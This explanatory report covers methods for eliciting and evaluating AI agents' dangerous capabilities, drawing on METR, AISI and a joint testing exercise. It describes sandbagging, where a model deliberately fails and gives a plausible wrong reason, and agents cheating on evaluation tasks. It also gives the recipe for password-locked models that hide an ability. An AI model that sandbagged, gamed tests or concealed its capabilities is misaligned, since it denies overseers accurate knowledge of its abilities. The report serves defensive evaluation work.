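A hypothetical agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and 51% of its failures are spurious (f = 0.51), as was the case for GPT-4o. Counting every spurious failure as a success raises its score to 71%, but this assumes that every repaired attempt would succeed (r = 1). If only 40% would (r = 0.4), as in METR's small repair experiment, the score is 52%. An alarm set at 60% would go off at the first score but not at the second. Evaluators can estimate r by repairing and rerunning a random sample of the spurious failures, which takes less work than rerunning all of them.

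Excluding attempts can also inflate a score. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) excludes every run that failed because of a server error. METR's own software caused some of these errors, but the agent probably caused others, and an agent that crashes its computer through careless work has failed the task. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed and ten end in server errors. Excluding all ten raises the score from 40% to 44%. If the agent caused five of the errors, only the other five attempts should be excluded, which gives a score of 42%.

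Keeping every failed attempt can also mislead evaluators. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a network outage produced 109 results marked as failures, which had nothing to do with the agent. It also reports that about 78% of the results marked "ok" proved nothing, because the checks behind them were too weak. An evaluator who reviewed only the failures would find the outage but not these unproven successes.

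Undeserved successes are common enough to matter. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluators correct undeserved failures but don't look for undeserved successes, every correction raises the score.

METR nevertheless has stricter rules for overturning a success. A developer that wants to release a model would benefit from a low score, and could get one by declaring the model's successes spurious. METR recommends changing and rerunning a task because of a spurious success only if the agent or the task has a clear bug, or if a new trial with people shows that the task has become much easier. It also says evaluators should not use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat to lower the total. METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming.

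These rules favour a high estimate, which makes sense for an early warning because a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. But a false alarm might lead a developer to restrict a harmless model and to take the next alarm less seriously. Publishing the original score beside the corrected one, with the number of attempts that changed, would let readers see how much an alarm depends on the labels.

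### Who should check the labels

A developer's staff know the model and the scaffold best, but they have the strongest interest in the result. METR proposes that a third party read the transcripts from the test set and confirm that every failed attempt has an explanation and that the evaluator was justified in leaving it as a failure. The developer would have to hand over the transcripts as well as the scores. Outside evaluators may have the opposite bias, because finding a hidden capability would make their work look more important. Their labels need checking too.

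METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to make such an improvement. If it succeeds, some of the remaining failures were fixable, however evaluators had labeled them. How much a failed attempt shows depends on how hard the team tried. METR recommends separately testing the whole procedure, for example by applying it to a model whose abilities evaluators already know.

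Failures are hardest to label as fixable or real when the model itself is unusual. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same action many times, made simple arithmetic errors and behaved more like a chatbot than an agent. Changing the scaffold improved its performance significantly, and METR thought that basic further training for agent work might also bring a significant improvement. METR spent less time on elicitation for this model than for others. It speculated that more effort would not change the overall results much, but was not confident.

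### Deliberate failures

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the training-bug task, it could blame the wrong part of the program and give a plausible reason. The transcript might look exactly like one from a model that had misunderstood the code. An evaluator following METR's rules would count the mistake as a real failure and leave it in the score, but would repair a refusal or a badly formatted answer. A developer could produce the same result by training a model to fail particular tasks.

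Reading transcripts is a weak defence against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, unless the model writes down what it is doing. METR acknowledged that its DeepSeek-V3 evaluations were not robust to sandbagging. Active elicitation makes this deception harder, because a model that has learned to fail under one prompt may still succeed after the evaluator changes the prompt or trains the model further.

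## Designing tasks that isolate the intended capability

Sorting failures after a test is slow, and evaluators can disagree about the labels, so it is better to remove unrelated hurdles beforehand. In *Bounty*, an early call for new tasks, METR wanted results that would show ability rather than "a bug, loophole, or unexpected difficulty". To build such a task, an evaluator has to decide what it should require, confirm that a correct solution passes, and then vary the requirements one at a time to see which cause failures.

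### Listing the demands

The evaluator starts by writing down everything an agent has to do to pass, and uses the threat model to mark which skills belong to the target capability. Suppose that in the first version of the training-bug task, the engineer saved the log as one very long screenshot, and the agent receives only the image file. The list might look like this:

| Demand | Part of the target? | What the evaluator does |
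|---|---|---|
| Notice the restart in a long log | Yes | Keeps the whole log |
| Work out why the restart made the program repeat its data | Yes | Gives no hints |
| Read the log from an image | No, training programs write their logs as text | Supplies a text file |
| Count lines in the code | No | Adds line numbers to the file viewer |
| Write the answer in an exact form | No | Accepts any answer that clearly identifies the file and line |
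| Carry on when nobody answers questions | No, a scaffold can tell the agent to continue | States in the instructions that nobody will reply |

One rule in METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for task writers, is that tasks shouldn't be difficult for incidental reasons. METR prefers tasks that agents can do with code and text commands, and wants different tasks to depend on different skills. If every task needed a web browser, a small improvement to the browsing tool could suddenly push the overall score past an alarm threshold.

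To avoid refusals, METR suggests replacing a task that looks dangerous with a harmless one that needs the same skill. For instance, an agent might refuse to undo the training that stops a model from helping with crimes. METR would instead ask it to undo the training that makes a model refuse to talk about mathematics.

In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench. He calls difficulty "clerical" when it comes from the answer's format, as when an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a number-only field. Long output instructions tend to cause these errors, so the best fix is often a shorter specification and a more tolerant grader.

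A change meant to help an agent can make it perform worse. METR suggests telling agents how much of their token budget remains, so that they don't submit too early. But when Bercovich's group gave agents similar warnings about time, with ten minutes left and then five, the agents began to act irrationally towards the end. Evaluators should therefore test each intended improvement before adopting it.

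Nobody will think of every demand in advance. Bercovich saw GPT-5 open files in nano, a text editor designed for a person at a keyboard, and get stuck there. Few task writers would have included exiting a text editor in their list of demands. Bercovich recommends running a new task in batches of five attempts, looking for what the failures have in common, and adding any demands they reveal to the list.

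### Confirming that a correct solution passes

A reference solution is a script that solves the task in the same environment the agent will use. Running it shows whether the files, tools and grader work together. Bercovich objects to reference solutions that go straight to the answer, because the task's author may know things the agent can't discover. He wants the script to investigate first, using commands that would reveal the fault to someone who didn't already know it.

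For the training-bug task, a script that wrote "loader.py:214" into the answer file would earn full marks even if the log were missing. A better script would open the log, find the restart, check that the program repeated its data afterwards, and trace the repetition to a line of code. In the version that supplies the log as a screenshot, the script's author would discover at the first step that the agent's tools can't open the log as text.

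Evaluators should test the grader with wrong answers too. METR's *Quality Assurance* advises checking that an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available each get the expected score. It also makes sense to submit the right answer in several wordings, since a grader that rejects one of them will give false reassurance about what the model can do.

METR usually requires a person to test the task by attempting it. The tester must be fairly skilled in the subject and must not be the task's author. They should have the same instructions, files and software as the agent. If the task is too long for a full attempt, the tester can explore the environment, describe how they would approach the problem and get hints to speed up the work.

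The tester needs the same resources as the agent. Someone who opened the screenshot on a monitor could easily read the log and would approve the task. The same person, limited to the agent's text tools, would probably notice the problem within minutes.

Even then, a person can miss obstacles that only affect models. METR mentions online services that block visitors who behave like bots, and tasks that depend on how quickly the model replies. Bercovich points out that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds but get stuck in an interactive terminal program that people find easy. A person completing the task shows that it is possible, but the evaluator still has to find out whether a model can get through the set-up.

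### Positive controls and paired versions

A positive control keeps a task's format and tools but replaces the target problem with a trivial one. If a model fails the control, something in the set-up is blocking it. A paired version of the task keeps the target problem and changes one other demand, to test whether that demand is causing the failures.

Suppose an evaluator runs three versions of the training-bug task, with ten attempts at each. All the numbers are invented.

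| Version | Log | Bug | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Screenshot | The data-loading fault | 0 of 10 |
| Paired version | Text | The data-loading fault | 6 of 10 |
| Positive control | Screenshot | Trivial, because the log names the faulty line | 1 of 10 |

On its own, the original result could mean that the model can't find the bug or that the screenshot is stopping it. The paired text version rules out the first explanation, because the model found the same bug six times. If the two versions were equally hard, all six passes would fall in the text group only about 0.5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

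The control shows how much the set-up gets in the way. The model failed nine of the ten control attempts even though the log named the faulty line, so weak debugging can't explain those failures. The single pass shows that the grader can accept an answer from this agent. Its transcript may also contain a way around the problem, such as a text-recognition program that the other attempts didn't use.

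If getting through the screenshot and finding the bug are independent, the expected pass rate on the original is

0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

and the chance of ten failures in a row is

(1 − 0.06)¹⁰ = 0.54

A model that finds this bug in 60% of its attempts would therefore fail all ten attempts at the original task more than half the time. If an evaluator started with even odds that the model is this capable, ten failures on the original would leave a 35% chance that it is. Ten failures on the version with the text log would leave about a 0.01% chance, provided that nothing else blocks every attempt.

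These estimates are rough because one pass in ten is consistent with a true pass rate on the control anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Over that range, the chance of ten failures on the original falls from 98% to 4%. Control attempts are usually short, so the evaluator can run more of them. If the model had passed the control ten times out of ten, its true pass rate would be at least 74% at 95% confidence, and the screenshot could no longer explain ten straight failures.

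Other results would have different explanations:

| Hard bug, text log | Trivial bug, screenshot | Likely reason for failing the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly passes | Mostly fails | The screenshot |
| Fails | Mostly passes | The bug is too hard for this model, at least with this budget and scaffold |
| Mostly passes | Mostly passes | The combination, for example because reading the screenshot uses up tokens needed for the search |
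| Fails | Fails | Unclear |

If the model fails both variants, the evaluator needs a fourth version, with the trivial bug and a text log. If the model passes that version, the grader, the answer file and the basic tools must work, so the screenshot is a hurdle, but the model's failure on the hard bug in text is reasonable evidence that it can't find the bug. If the model fails the fourth version too, a fault common to all four, such as a broken grader, could explain every failure, and the evaluator would have learned nothing about the model's debugging.

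These comparisons depend on changing one thing at a time. The control's log should be as long as the original's, because a short screenshot may be readable when a long one isn't. The trivial bug must be impossible to find without the log, or the agent could pass the control by glancing at the code and never reading the screenshot. A paired version that offered four possible lines would let a model with no debugging skill pass a quarter of the time by guessing.

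### Raising the budget

After removing the other obstacles, the evaluator raises the token and time limits until the score stops improving. In its example protocol, METR sets a minimum computing budget of twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If the training bug takes an engineer four hours at $100 an hour, the minimum is $800 per attempt. AISI's attempts with 50-million-token limits cost about $10 on average, so METR's minimum is generous for long tasks.

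Seeing a score level off takes many attempts. With ten attempts and a true pass rate of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so an increase from six passes to seven could easily be chance. Evaluators can reduce this noise by pooling results from many tasks that use the same scaffold. Bercovich also suggests awarding partial credit, which would show how the quality of an agent's work changes with time instead of recording every unfinished attempt as zero.

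### METR's checks on the whole procedure

A sound task can still give a misleading result if evaluators elicit the model badly, so METR adds checks on the elicitation procedure. One check compares scores on separate development and test tasks. According to METR, a much higher score on the development tasks may mean that evaluators have tailored the agent too closely to them. This tailoring can make the agent worse at other work, so METR suggests also trying a less tailored version on the test tasks. Turtayev and colleagues' InterCode-CTF score lacks this check.

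METR also looks at how success varies with task difficulty. It expects an agent to pass nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest. Low scores on easy tasks may point to a problem with elicitation, while passes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses.

Easy tasks work as positive controls for a test suite. If a hurdle unrelated to the tested capability blocks 30% of attempts at every difficulty level, the agent can't score above about 70% on the simplest tasks, and that ceiling gives an estimate of how often the hurdle blocks attempts. The method misses hurdles that affect only long tasks, such as a small token budget. It also assumes that tasks easy for people are easy for models, which isn't always true.

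Large swings in score between attempts are another warning sign. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task. The scaffold may be crashing in some attempts, or the instructions may have two reasonable interpretations.

METR recommends testing the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4, whose abilities evaluators already know. A surprisingly low score would suggest a fault in the procedure. A normal score is weaker evidence that the procedure works, because the next model may format its answers differently or refuse tasks that the reference model accepted.

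METR's most demanding check uses a model whose developer has trained it to hide an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) explains how to make one. Its researchers trained a model on two sets of answers to the same problems. When the prompt began and ended with the password, the training answer came from a strong model. Otherwise, it came from a weak one:

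training data = {(problem, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + problem + password, strong answer)}

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the prompts paired with weak answers, 20% had no password and 80% had a wrong one, which presumably taught the model to respond to the exact phrase rather than to any odd sentence.

The evaluator then runs the full procedure on the locked model without using the password. METR's standard is that the lock should make no difference to the final score. A simple measure of partial success is

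share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 10% at first, 50% after elicitation and 60% with the password, the evaluators have recovered 80% of the hidden ability. METR considers this check useful but hasn't made it a firm requirement.

The check can miss a flaw that makes the task impossible. If every log is an unreadable screenshot, the model scores zero with and without the password, and the matching scores make the procedure appear to meet METR's standard. Evaluators first need a positive control to show that the model can pass at all.

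### The international joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran in 2025. The participants wanted to improve testing methods more than to measure particular models. In the cybersecurity part, they ran two unnamed open models, E and F, on Cybench and on 79 InterCode tasks. Each model had ten attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The participants then changed the token limit, prompt, tools or temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) while holding nearly everything else constant.

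Most of these changes hardly affected the scores, which surprised the researchers. Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench brought almost no extra successes, even though the model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. The reason an attempt stopped is therefore only a clue to why it failed, and evaluators have to raise the limit to find out. This result may not apply to current models, because doubling is a small increase and AISI's later tests with stronger agents found gains all the way to 50 million tokens.

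The experiment with tools was less revealing than it seems, because the participants removed the agents' Python tool but left Python installed, and the agents ran it from the command line. On InterCode, Model E used about 13 times as many tokens as before and Model F about 120 times as many. Scores fell only slightly, but with a tighter token limit many of those workarounds might have failed. Seah and colleagues suggest removing Python completely in future tests.

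Changing one setting at a time can also hide its effect. If an unreachable file makes a task impossible, a better prompt won't help, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that prompts don't matter. The environment in this exercise had such faults, and a keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Those percentages measure how often agents encountered a fault, which isn't always why they failed.

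The instructions for InterCode's Task 79 referred to a file called `encrypt.txt`, but the file was named `encrypt.py`. Seah and colleagues attribute four of ten failed attempts directly to this mistake. A reference solution would have exposed the error only if its author had followed the instructions instead of opening `encrypt.py` because they already knew the name. In Task 7, a file that opened normally in a web browser was unreachable from the test machine, and both models failed all ten attempts.

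Some tasks may have been classified as hard only because the agents couldn't reach the internet. Seah and colleagues classified a task as hard if agents passed it less than half the time. A language model that scanned the transcripts flagged failed connections in almost all of the roughly 40 hard InterCode tasks, but in very few easy ones. However, agents that are stuck may also be more likely to look for help online.

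Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39% when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's changed little. Other settings restricted how varied Model F's output could be, which may explain the difference. Model F passed some attempts and failed others on 57% of the InterCode tasks, and Model E did so on 49%, so a single attempt would often have been misleading. Attempts beyond the fifth reduced the uncertainty in the average score only slightly.

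UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives three practical lessons. Evaluators should try several settings on a few representative tasks before the main test, set the token limit beyond the point where scores level off, and make sure agents have everything they need for each task. UK AISI acknowledges that the exercise covered few models and had limited statistical power. The lesson about resources has the strongest support, because anyone can confirm that a file is misnamed without using statistics.

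The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Human reviewers could mark an attempt "NA" when a technical failure prevented them from judging the agent's behaviour. Capability tests would benefit from the same option, since a crashed attempt doesn't show that the agent lacks the capability.

### Elicitation requirements for developers

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes detailed rules on elicitation. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI law, according to EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter could still influence what people expect of developers elsewhere.

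Under the chapter reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, developers who sign the Code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios, and the tools and scaffolds they expect customers to use. Evaluation teams must have suitable access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, including a helpful-only model if one exists.

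The chapter also calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and requires enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that might artificially lower a score. Developers must explain to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would probably reveal a problem that spoils every attempt, such as the screenshot, but there is only a 23% chance that they would include a fault that affects one attempt in twenty. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

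The Code's appendix on evaluations requires "internal validity", and its glossary lists ways to demonstrate this, including controlling for confounding factors, varying individual parts of a test and inspecting transcripts in detail. A developer could use the methods described here, but the Code doesn't explicitly require positive controls or paired versions, so the developer could choose other methods from the list. People could also disagree about what counts as "state of the art", since there is no agreed measure of elicitation.

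An early threshold for Anthropic's ASL-3, a level of stronger safeguards, had more specific terms. Barnes, whose organisation METR helped draft them, recalls that a 10% success rate was enough to pass a task. Evaluators also had to spend about $1,000 on computing per task and improve the agent on similar development tasks. Outsiders could check terms like these more easily than a promise to use the best methods, but fixed amounts become outdated as prices and models change. METR (2025) has since written an example framework based on the EU Code, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins.

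Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation for one of their 2025 models. Anthropic described revising its prompts after analysing failures. OpenAI reported results from 12 attempts at capture-the-flag tasks, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation from the other five companies, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. They may have done some without reporting it, but readers have no basis for treating a low score from them as reassuring.

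### What better tasks cost

METR designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Controls and paired versions add to the work. A suite of 40 tasks with ten attempts each needs 400 runs, and four versions of every task would need 1,600. At $10 per attempt, the computing cost would rise from $4,000 to $16,000, which is small compared with the cost of the staff who write and check the tasks. Evaluators can save effort by sharing a control among tasks that use the same tools and answer format, and by building paired versions only for tasks that the model fails.

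Removing difficulties can also make a task less realistic. METR wants tasks to include mundane problems such as broken software installations, messy data and unhelpful search results, because an autonomous agent would have to deal with them. Bercovich wants the difficulty to come from the problem, not the environment. Both can be right, because METR is testing whether agents can act in the world, while Bercovich is writing a benchmark of technical skill. An evaluator concerned about both human-assisted and autonomous misuse could run a clean version of a task and a messy one. A model that passes only the clean version may already be useful to a person who can fix such problems.

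Help can also do part of the task for the model. If the evaluator converts the screenshot to text but keeps only the 200 lines around the restart, the model no longer has to find the relevant part of the log. Passing is then weaker evidence of capability than it would be with the whole log, but failing is stronger evidence that the capability is missing, because the model missed the bug even when given the right lines.

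Evaluators can add help in stages to find out which part of a task the agent can't do. METR suggests creating easier variants by giving more guidance or part of the solution. For example, the agent could first receive the full log, then a note that the run had restarted, then the name of the faulty file. If it passes only after the last hint, it can probably recognise the fault but not locate it. Evaluators should report the amount of help with every pass, and shouldn't count a pass with hints as a pass on the original task.

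Making a task easier to start may also open shortcuts. For example, if a text folder accidentally includes the reference solution, an agent could pass by copying it. Bercovich reports that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks in an audit of five public benchmarks. He recommends running a version that asks the agent to cheat, to find weaknesses before the real test.

### What to report with a failure

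METR wants evaluators to explain every failed attempt, list any warning signs, and say whether they believe their safety margin is large enough. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks the institute's researchers to record elicitation methods that didn't help as well as those that did. Readers can then see how hard the team tried before it accepted a low score.

The results of the control and the paired version belong next to the original score, together with the model version, the scaffold and the budget. For the invented training-bug task, a short entry might contain the following:

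| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Original task | 0 of 10 passed |
| Model and set-up | Helpful-only version, command line and Python, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Reference solution | Passes with the text log, but can't read the screenshot |
| Positive control | 1 of 10 passed |
| Paired version with a text log | 6 of 10 passed |
| Causes of the ten failures | Misread the screenshot in eight, blamed the wrong code in two |
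| Attempts that reached the token limit | None |
| Conclusion | The failure is not evidence that the model can't find this bug |

The evaluator should compare the text version's pass rate of six in ten with the alarm threshold and exclude the original task from the capability score.
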